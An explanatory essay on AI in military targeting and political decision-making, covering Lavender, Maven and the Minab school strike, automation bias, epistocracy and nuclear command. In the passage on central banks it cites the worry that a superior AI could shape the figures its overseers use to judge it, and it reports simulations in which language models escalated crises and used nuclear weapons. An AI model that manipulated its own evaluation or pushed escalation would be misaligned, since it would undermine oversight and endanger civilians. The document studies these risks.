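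On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay or extra danger to the attacker's troops. Suppose a slower check would halve a system's errors. If 200 of every 1,000 people the system classifies as targets are civilians, the slower check would spare 100 of them. If only 10 are civilians, it would spare 5. The same delay might be legally required in the first case but not in the second.

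Wolf also applies this test to the choice between human analysts and an AI. If the AI is slower or makes more mistakes, the commander has to weigh competing considerations. But if her headquarters already has a system that is as fast as her analysts and mistakes fewer civilians for fighters, she has little reason not to use it. She would find it hard to argue that using it was not feasible.

In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha reaches a similar view from the US military's legal manual. She writes that the law doesn't require any specific technology, but it does require commanders to assess the available information in good faith. She argues that this includes learning how their AI systems work and building them into their planning. Her argument amounts to a duty to consult the AI, though commanders need not accept every recommendation.

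The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that promotes the law of war, also reports the argument that faster and wider analysis could help attackers spare civilians. Whether it does depends on how many attacks follow. If an army's analysts approve 100 targets and 10 are civilian, an AI with half their error rate that produces 400 targets will include 20 civilian ones. If the army attacks every target, it will hit 20 civilian targets instead of 10. A lower error rate is a reason to use the AI to check targets, but not to attack more of them.

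Writers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the legal standard. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* predicts that parts of the law will become more objective. This could help civilians, because a court could compare a commander's error rate with the one her software would have achieved. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will decline if states treat a probability as a substitute for legal judgement. The warning is most convincing for proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can't measure whether a number of deaths is excessive, even if it can forecast that number better than any officer.

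### When the AI says "not a target"

An AI can disagree with a commander's staff by judging that a building they want to attack is civilian, or that one they believe is civilian is a weapons store. Suppose it classifies 90 per cent of weapons stores and 90 per cent of civilian buildings correctly, and its mistakes are independent of the staff's. The staff have a list of 100 suspected weapons stores, of which 80 are stores. They have also judged 200 other buildings to be civilian, but 10 of these are stores.

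| Disagreement | Buildings | Weapons stores | Civilian buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff suspect a store, AI says "not a target" | 26 | 8 | 18 |
| Staff see a civilian building, AI says "target" | 28 | 9 | 19 |

In both rows, only about a third of the buildings are weapons stores, so the commander should hold fire in either case unless she can find out more. She should therefore follow the AI when its advice is "not a target" but not when its advice is "target", even though it is equally accurate about both kinds of building.

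The law also supports this. If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to treat him as one. A similar rule covers houses, schools and other normally civilian buildings. A warning from a reliable system creates doubt, but a recommendation to attack doesn't by itself remove it. Mistakenly holding back is also easier to correct than mistakenly attacking, because the army may be able to attack a weapons store it missed the next day but can't undo the deaths it has caused.

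A commander should still be able to overrule the warning when she has good evidence of her own, such as a drone pilot watching the launch crew load a rocket. A launcher that is about to fire may kill civilians elsewhere. And if attackers always obeyed the warning, an enemy would have a strong incentive to learn how to make a launcher look like an ambulance.

She also needs to know whether the system has found signs that a target is civilian or has merely failed to flag it. Wolf gives the example of a system that flags a person only if he shows every feature associated with an armed group. It might be right about 99 per cent of the people it flags and still miss half of the group's members. If it did not flag a man the staff already suspected, that would be weak evidence that he was a civilian.

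### Is following the AI an excuse?

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) imagine an AI that flags a building as a weapons store because of its size, heat and pattern of activity. Missiles hit the building within minutes, and it turns out to have been a shelter for displaced families. The commander says she followed the system.

Courts judge commanders by what they could reasonably have known at the time. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic over destruction he had ordered, because he had judged it necessary based on the information available to him. Later, in the case of Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Trabucco and Larsen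 call this the "reasonable commander" standard.

The law also does not clearly forbid relying on a machine. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* concludes that no current rule requires human judgement in selecting and attacking targets. So the commander may have made an honest mistake and committed no crime if the system had a good record with buildings like this one, she had no sign of trouble, and there was no time for another check.

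She can then cite her reliance on the system in her defence, but she still has to show that relying on it was reasonable. Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander cannot escape blame by pointing to the software when people approved the attack. In their view, she must disregard a system that keeps making errors, even if her superiors have ordered her to use it. They demand more of her than Simpson does, who would excuse her if she used the system as instructed.

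Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders must train their subordinates, step in to prevent crimes and punish those who commit them. A commander can be guilty if she should have known about a crime, even if she did not. Training software would mean testing and correcting it, and any punishment would fall on the people responsible, who might include developers and procurement officers as well as the commander. The commander would also have a duty to question the system's recommendations.

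This proposal to adapt the law faces a difficulty. Command responsibility holds a commander to account for someone else's crime, but, as Scharf and Bazzy accept, software can't intend a crime. If no human in the chain had a guilty mind, it is unclear what crime she failed to prevent. Opacity also creates a perverse incentive, because the less a commander can find out about a system, the more easily she can say she could not have known it was unreliable. A court could remove this incentive by asking whether she should have relied on a system whose record nobody could show her.

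By that standard, Simpson is right if the system had a defect that careful testing missed. The commander could not have found it, and any blame belongs to the institution. He is too lenient on her if she had already seen the system mistake shelters for weapons stores, or if she never asked how often it did.

### The standard that officers don't have

An officer writing for The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander facing this decision. At 2.47 in the morning, an ally's AI recommends a strike with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to decide and has never met the people who supplied the intelligence. He asks his legal officer whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own. He authorises the strike, which goes as planned, and thinks about it for six months afterwards.

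Australia has not published an answer to his question. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", Britain for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for appropriate judgement and care. In September 2025, 42 countries, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control". None of these phrases specifies how sure a commander must be or what she must check, and neither does the score of 0.94. If the system's scores are accurate, about 6 in 100 targets with that score will be wrong. If nobody has compared the scores with what the targets turned out to be, the score may mean very little.

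The Cove's article suggests drills that units could try now. In one, the operator reads out the score, the model's name and the source of its data before the commander approves anything. In another, the legal officer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence that doesn't depend on the AI. A rule that the answer must be yes would prevent a commander from attacking on the AI's advice alone. Her forces would miss some real targets that only the software can recognise, and the enemy might use them to kill her soldiers. An army that wants to relax the rule should first have to show how often its system is right about targets that its analysts can't confirm.

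## What happens to human decisions when AI recommends the targets?

Armies already use AI to help choose targets, although none is known to have published how often the AI's recommendations are right. People still approve the attacks, but Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds approving some of them. The American military helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a day using software that nobody has shown to be better than human analysts.

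### How a recommendation reaches the officer

Armies designate, identify, analyse, track, vet and approve targets, and software can help at every step, according to Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. The American military does much of this work in the Maven Smart System, a program from the software company Palantir. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes staff planning strikes by clicking and dragging, which turns hours or days of work into minutes. A typical recommendation goes through these stages, though an army may repeat or skip some:

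| Stage | What the software can do | What a person can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Combining data | Brings together satellite images, radar and intelligence reports | Correct an old record or add a missing one |
| Listing and ranking | Suggests targets and an order of priority | Remove a target or look for one that the software missed |
| Matching a weapon | Suggests munitions and works out the fuel needed | Choose a smaller weapon or a safer time |
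| Legal review and approval | Presents the assembled file | Refuse the target or ask for more evidence |
| Last review before the strike | Compares new images with old ones, if somebody asks | Call off the strike |

The officer who approves a strike can stop it, but she depends on everyone before her. If a record wrongly lists a school as a barracks, the ranking, the choice of weapon and the legal opinion may all rest on that record. Several people can then approve the target without any of them checking it independently. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, makes a similar point about software in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). He says a flaw in the software's design can easily cause outsized problems because the software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

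People have far more time to check a fixed target than a moving one. Albergotti's sources say that a fixed site, such as a military base, usually comes from a list that the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers check each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A lorry carrying missiles, by contrast, may drive away within minutes. According to Albergotti, the military mostly uses AI for unknown or moving targets.

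### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of a system called Lavender. It rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. The officers said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 per cent of them right. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters.

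The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. If they did so, they did not defer to Lavender. Computer records of how long officers kept each file open and how many targets they rejected could help settle the dispute, but the military has not released them.

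Other evidence supports parts of the officers' account. Human Rights Watch examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza, some of them based on AI, and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Just Security cites reporting that officers often treated Lavender's recommendations as if they were human decisions.

If the officers' account is accurate, what the check covered was a bigger problem than how long it took. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 were wrongly marked. Checking that the target was a man would catch any women among them, but even ten minutes of the same check would miss a civilian man who had the same name as a fighter or was using a fighter's old phone.

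The army probably also had time for a better check. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. About 150 officers working eight hours a day could have spent an hour on each name and finished in about a month. Israel had just called up some 300,000 reservists, so it could probably have found that many people, although training them to analyse intelligence would have been harder.

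### The arithmetic of 1,000 targets

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that this was more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that the campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

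Accounts differ on how much of this was the work of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Kane and Chaudhry write that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise the first 1,000 or so targets. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Even this limited role could affect which places the military attacks, because analysts may not look closely at places the software hasn't identified.

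A single team working around the clock through the first day's 1,000 targets, one after another, would have had about 86 seconds for each. At the campaign's average pace, it would have had about four minutes. Kane and Chaudhry also cite the book *Project Maven* for a pace of 5,000 targets a day, which would leave 17 seconds for each.

These figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target. Many teams worked at once, and with 50 of them the first figure rises from 86 seconds to 72 minutes. Staff had also vetted many of the sites before the war began. But even a high average can include a few targets that nobody checked properly, and years-old vetting may be worse than none if it persuades reviewers that a site needs no further checks. It would be more useful to know when somebody last confirmed what was at each site and how many recommended targets reviewers rejected.

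Striking targets faster doesn't necessarily bring victory closer. Axios reported that by July the American commander in the region had told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Feldstein says that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. Even if the software correctly identifies a building as a missile store, a president can't tell from that whether destroying it will help to end the war.

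### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media say 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood on the site of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and The Washington Post (2026) reported that the building was on an American target list. American officials have told several news organisations that the United States was responsible, but by July the government had not directly accepted blame.

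Staff had several chances to discover the mistake. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that others missed the analyst's note and that the military's computer systems did not communicate with one another. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which may help explain why nobody updated the record.

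The military's databases also contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) says these alerts were part of the platform on which the Pentagon develops its targets. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

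How far AI contributed is disputed. O'Connor writes that press reports citing American officials blame over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list, and he argued that an AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) likewise reports that officials considered new technology an unlikely cause.

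The public evidence fits an old human mistake better than a false identification by AI. The AI-assisted process may still have contributed, because software that produces targets faster can pressure people to approve them faster. The reported rush is consistent with this, but commanders may also rush at the start of a war without any AI. Albergotti also wrote that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. The later reports of warnings in the database weaken that excuse, at least for the senior commanders who bypassed the warnings.

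If those reports are right, commanders in the Minab case accepted an entry on a target list and ignored a computer's warning about it, so the case is not simply one of too much trust in computers. A program can produce this kind of warning without AI, by comparing the date of the last check with today's date. The warning deserved more weight than the entry, because acting on it would have meant looking at the site again instead of bombing it.

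The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and assigned it to a general from outside the command running the war. Members of Congress say he submitted a first version in April. An American official told Cohen that the command then needed to look further, because the failures went back years and had many layers. In July, Associated Press (2026) still found no final account of the strike on the school, although the military had had evidence of it almost immediately. President Trump said that month that he did not think a conclusive report was possible. The Pentagon had still not released its findings when O'Connor's article appeared on 26 November.

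### When does approval amount to control?

Oliverio reports that witnesses warned Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control. The Minab strike supports their view, even if AI did not cause the mistake. According to published accounts, people had vetted the target and senior commanders had approved the strikes. They had the authority to stop the attack, but some relied on the old record and had no good reason to stop it, and others who saw the warnings reportedly chose not to.

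Congress may not know how often people have even that much control. Early in the war, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, was asked whether a person always approves strikes. He replied that he did not have that level of detail and was not looking for it, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a letter in June asking Congress to require that a human approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This is better than requiring approval alone, but it would be hard to enforce without a way to recognise genuine judgement. A low rejection rate would not prove that officers are rubber-stamping, because the recommendations might be good. An army could test for rubber-stamping in an exercise by secretly adding known schools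 and clinics to the target list and counting how many the officers catch, much as medical researchers have planted mistakes in AI advice.

The problem now extends beyond the American and Israeli militaries. In March 2025, NATO bought its own version of Maven for the command that runs its operations, about six months after setting out its requirements. Its officers may therefore have to judge recommendations based on another country's intelligence, as the commander does in The Cove's story. They will have more trouble spotting an outdated record if they can't see when or how the ally last checked it.

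### Soldiers, officials and war games

Long before language models, military crews had acted against correct computer information and relied on incorrect information. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system correctly showed it climbing. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing all three crew members, after the software mistook the aircraft for missiles. Telling crews to trust the computer less might have prevented the Patriot shootdowns, but it would not have helped the Vincennes crew, whose system was correct.

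Experiments suggest that knowing a little about AI can be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little more tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make some of them more likely to defer to AI when it is wrong. But the participants were members of the public, and their mistakes put no lives at risk.

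Professionals don't always prefer a machine's advice to a person's. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no sign that they followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who made the same prediction. The test took place soon after a national scandal in which authorities relying on an algorithm wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, so the civil servants may have been unusually wary. The study also did not put them under the time pressure of a wartime headquarters.

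Officers may also use systems they say they distrust. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, surveyed senior officers at war colleges in Pennsylvania and Rhode Island. In results published in 2023, he found that they could support adopting AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. He told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the military and the public both believe that humans should oversee such tools. But these surveys measure attitudes, and an officer who believes in oversight may still approve a target in 20 seconds if her superiors expect dozens a day.

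War games come closer to showing what a staff does. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a team at the US Army War College that played a game set in the Pacific in July 2025. The team had access to Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran the language model GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers at first discouraged the players from using it. As soon as they were free to use it, the players asked it for a plan and got one that looked sound but did not account for limits on their resources. They realised this after about half an hour, but one of them still defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

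The player kept defending the plan after the team had found the flaw, which is a clear example of automation bias. But the team did find the flaw in half an hour, and one player's remark doesn't show how common such behaviour is. The game also had no comparison team working without AI, so we can't tell whether its officers would have made a better plan or lost the half hour in some other way.

In another exercise that month, army strategists in training had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was much less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they evidently did not just copy it. But neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, which the instructor thought an obvious omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make the leap of reasoning that an unprecedented situation requires. That is far too broad a conclusion to draw from one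 exercise with a model that is now well out of date, especially as the humans made the same omission. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal. The exercise is better evidence of a narrower danger, that officers may assume they have thought of everything when an AI raises nothing more.

### Is the software better than the analysts?

The available figures for Maven show that it is less accurate than human analysts, which makes deferring to it harder to defend. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven was right less than 30 per cent of the time.

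If Maven's mistakes were independent of the analysts', an analyst would be right and Maven wrong in 33.6 per cent of cases (0.84 × 0.40), and the reverse would be true in 9.6 per cent (0.60 × 0.16). When only one of them was right, it would be the analyst 78 per cent of the time. An officer who deferred to Maven in those cases would therefore be right only 22 per cent of the time, whereas the AI in the earlier medical example was right in 77 per cent of its disagreements with the doctor.

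Identifying objects is only one of Maven's functions, and the current version may be much better at it. But the Pentagon is leaving itself little time to check. Kane and Chaudhry write that it now requires its staff to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. In May it also raised the number of companies that may supply models for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to test the models. For Lavender, the only known figure is the 90 per cent that the officers reported, and nobody has published how analysts would have done on the same names. So officers were reportedly deferring to AI before anyone had shown that it was better than they were.

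Targeting with AI could still turn out to be better than human targeting, which has also gone badly wrong. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and one that killed 10 civilians, including seven children, in 2021. An army would have to check what it had actually hit to find out whether AI makes such mistakes more or less common.

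Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on preventing civilian deaths, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", not whether a human or a machine decides. After a notable strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources said that by early July, four months after the Minab strike, nobody had asked the agency for such a review. An American official told Cohen that the Pentagon's own investigation had replaced it.

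## Would a wiser machine have a claim on presidents and voters?

In July 2025, somebody at a conference on bank regulation asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, what kept him up at night. One of his worries, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), was that a president might one day find that she "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation but can't really understand it either". He thought following it might be right in any single case, but that a society run this way could drift in a strange direction.

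A president in that position would have good reason to accept the model's forecasts, but the model would still have no right to obedience from her or the voters. Nobody has yet shown that any model is that good at a president's job.

The leaders known to use AI have described consulting it rather than deferring to it. In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion, such as what others had done or whether to do the complete opposite. Virginia Dignum, who studies responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that "we didn't vote for ChatGPT". Axios (2026) reports that Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has created two AI bots to apply the thinking of the last century's greatest economists to today. There is no evidence that either man adopted an answer merely because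 a machine gave it.

An adviser who always agrees is of little use as a second opinion. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, quotes Field Marshal Alan Brooke, who said after a row with Winston Churchill that Churchill should get rid of him if he ever pretended to agree. By that standard, a language model that repeats its user's view, as one did with the doctors' diagnoses, should not be kept as an adviser.

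### Why knowing best doesn't make anyone boss

Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy". Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, sets out the argument for it, which he takes from the philosopher David Estlund:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them.
2. Some people are better than others at knowing which these are.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the authority.
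4. So authority should go to them.

If an AI knew better than any person, the same argument would put it in charge.

Estlund accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009). We defer to a doctor about what is wrong with us, but her right to operate comes mainly from our consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its right to rule needs some other basis. Estlund thinks this basis must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, which excludes views such as the belief that one's own race should rule others. If one religion were true, its followers would know best about many things, but that wouldn't entitle them to rule atheists, who can reasonably doubt it. Citizens could reasonably doubt an AI's wisdom too, even if it was wise.

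The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". But Estlund rests democracy on more than numbers, and compares it to a jury trial. A jailer must hold a convicted prisoner even if he thinks the jury got it wrong. The verdict binds him partly because trials do better than chance, but they needn't be the most accurate method available. On this view, an AI that chose better policies than voters do would still have no authority to cancel an election, just as a brilliant detective has none to overrule a jury.

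Another philosopher, Jason Brennan, answers this objection by arguing that incompetent people have no right to power over others, according to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. He thinks this is enough, without showing that experts have a right to rule. His argument is a serious challenge to letting badly informed people vote, but it gives little support to an AI's claim to power. Similarly, a hospital should stop an incompetent surgeon from operating, but that doesn't allow the best surgeon to operate on a patient who refuses.

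*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises another objection, based on equal standing. It argues that people authorise their leaders conditionally, as rough equals, but that if they believed an adviser was superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist it and the authorisation would become unconditional. This prediction is doubtful, since doctors often reject advice from software they know to be better. If it did come true, though, the loss would be real, because a voter who thinks the president is wrong can now argue with the president's supporters or stand for election against her, and both depend on people believing that an ordinary citizen might be right.

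Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects epistocracy without relying on what reasonable people would accept. Following an expert makes up for my poor judgement only if I am better at picking the expert than at answering the question myself. I can pick a good shoemaker because I can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them. But I can judge a moral expert's record only by my own moral views, so people with different values will pick different experts. An AI could therefore earn nearly everyone's trust in its forecasts of how many people a war would kill, but it couldn't earn trust in the same way for its judgement of whether the war was worth it.

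These arguments are about who may give orders, and they aren't reasons for a president to ignore good advice. When she follows a model's forecast, she keeps the right to decide, and she owes it to voters to use the best information she can get. Dignum is right that nobody voted for ChatGPT, but presidents also take advice from chief scientists, who are unelected. Voters would have a better complaint if the president hid her reliance on the model or let it make the value judgements they elected her to make.

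### Good decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher worries that growing reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions, even if the decisions are good and nobody gives AI a right to rule. He uses "algocracy" for a system in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do. He argues that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them for those decisions to be legitimate, and that relying on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.

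Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse. The software puts each item wherever there is shelf space, so very different products sit side by side and workers can't find anything without its directions. The system is efficient and its purpose is obvious, but no human can keep track of it. Danaher fears that a series of sensible improvements will make governments just as hard to follow. He thinks citizens must be able to examine the factors a system uses, not just know its general purpose, such as catching tax evaders.

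He is reluctant to recommend resistance, though, because software could help an understaffed tax office catch more evaders and, if carefully built, might treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He ends up pessimistic because he doubts that any single remedy, including human review, would preserve both these benefits and public understanding.

Much government without AI would also fail Danaher's standard, since few citizens can examine a central bank's models. It may matter more whether the person affected can contest the result. If software picks a taxpayer for an audit, she can show her receipts to a human auditor, and it hardly matters why the software picked her. A defendant whose sentence depends on a prediction that he will reoffend has no such evidence to offer. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a secret risk score called COMPAS, but it required warnings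 about the score's limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites later research in which the tool did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information.

### Don't leaders already defer to experts?

Elected governments let central banks set interest rates and often do what scientific advisers recommend. Few voters could follow the reasoning behind these decisions, yet most accept the arrangement. If the arrangement is legitimate, it is hard to see why following a better adviser would be illegitimate just because that adviser is a machine.

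Tucker calls expertise "necessary but not sufficient" for giving power to unelected officials. If expertise were the only reason for central banks' power, an independent body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. Central banks make the decision themselves because politicians have an incentive to seek popularity now even if it causes inflation later, so people don't trust their promises. Central banks are therefore a precedent for constraining politicians, but a poor one for obeying whoever is cleverest. An AI adviser would be more like the body that only publishes advice.

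Still, what makes central banks acceptable can serve as a set of tests for AI.

| Test | Central bank | AI advising a president |
|---|---|---|
| A mandate | The legislature sets a goal that outsiders can monitor, such as low inflation | Possible for a forecast, but not for "Should we go to war?" |
| Rivals who can check | Outside economists, legislators' staff and dissenting committee members | Human experts and other companies' models |
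| Power to dismiss | The legislature can change or abolish the bank's independence | The president can stop using it, if her staff can manage without it |

Tucker would delegate a decision only if the public broadly agrees on its purpose and it involves no big choices about values or about who gains and who loses. Money and Banking explains that central banks choose their instruments, but the law sets their goals. Scientific advice can pass a similar test. Viehoff imagines that citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, in which case the chief scientist's directions on how to do so may bind them. But how many months of schooling to give up is not a scientific question, and an AI's answer to it would have no more authority than the scientist's.

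Human experts are already difficult to check. In 2011 the British MP George Mudie complained to the governor of the Bank of England that MPs could only ask simple questions and listen to "very erudite explanations". Tucker, who was also giving evidence, recalls answering that Parliament could change or abolish the whole arrangement.

Rost thinks that reply would fail with a machine far more capable than its overseers. A central bank that explains itself badly must still answer to a committee that can judge its results, and politicians can still replace its leaders. These checks work separately for a bank, but with a vastly superior AI they would weaken together, because each depends on the overseers' ability to assess its work. The AI might also learn to shape the figures they use to judge it. This objection is strong where only experts can tell whether a policy worked, but weaker where everyone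 can see the results, as when prices double.

The law makes Federal Reserve governors hard to dismiss so that they can make unpopular decisions. Fortune (2026) notes that President Trump tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, and the Supreme Court decided in her favour. In August 2026 he revived the attempt, according to Axios, and gave her 21 days to answer allegations of mortgage fraud. An AI adviser has no such protection, and a president can replace it quickly. This keeps the president in charge, but it also lets her ask five models and follow the one that supports what she already wanted to do. Voters might then mistake her choice for deference to a superior adviser.

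### Advice on going to war

Most debate about military AI concerns how armies fight. Toni Erskine and Steven Miller, who study international politics, have drawn attention to the earlier decision of whether to use force at all. A few political leaders usually make that decision, with advice from senior officers. The dangers of using AI for it include automation bias, lost skills and confusion over who is responsible.

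Defenders of AI in these meetings make a limited case for using it to narrow down the military options when time is short, help commanders picture how a plan might unfold, and warn people when they are too exhausted to decide. On 12 September 2001, reporters described President Bush's advisers as puffy-eyed from lack of sleep. Humans would still make every decision, and the defenders accept that the risks may outweigh the benefits.

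Warnings about fatigue are the easiest of these uses to justify, because they don't affect which options the president considers. Narrowing the options is more troubling. If software cuts 20 possible responses to three, the president may never learn that one of the 17 it removed was a blockade or an offer of talks. Her staff could reduce this danger by listing their own options before they see the software's, and by showing her what it left out.

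A president would also struggle to find out how good a model's advice was. Suppose she makes ten decisions about using military force in one term, and the model's advice proves right in eight. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well 5.5 per cent of the time, so among 20 models that were no better than chance, we would expect about one to have such a record. Even this assumes that historians could agree on which decisions were right, when nobody can see what the other choice would have led to.

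A president also needs reasons she can give to other people. Under the United Nations Charter, a country that claims self-defence must point to an armed attack, and a model's recommendation is not evidence of one. If the model leads her staff to satellite images of an invasion force, they can check the images and show them to Congress and to allies. Without evidence like this, she can't make a case to the people she is asking to fight.

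Crisis simulations give some reason for caution. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight invented countries. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. In early 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London played three newer models against one another in 21 nuclear crises, and at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of them. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 200 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions.

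These models played leaders rather than advising them, and Payne's games had no human players for comparison. People also take risks in games that they would never take in office. So the results don't show that an AI adviser would push a real president towards nuclear war, but they suggest that a model can be excellent at mathematics or medicine and still need separate testing before anyone relies on it in a crisis.

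### Who decides on nuclear weapons?

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House (2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House transcript, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

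Nuclear diplomacy has mostly gone badly since then. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nevertheless suggests that nuclear-armed states may agree more easily on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions. In September, American and Chinese security experts proposed safeguards for military AI that build on the Lima principle but bind neither government, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). The experts were concerned, for example, that an AI might interfere with a nuclear command network and leave the other side only minutes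 to decide how to respond.

Some governments may also see an advantage in giving up human control. Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may doubt that a president would retaliate, but a machine can't back down out of fear. This also makes the machine more dangerous if it is wrong.

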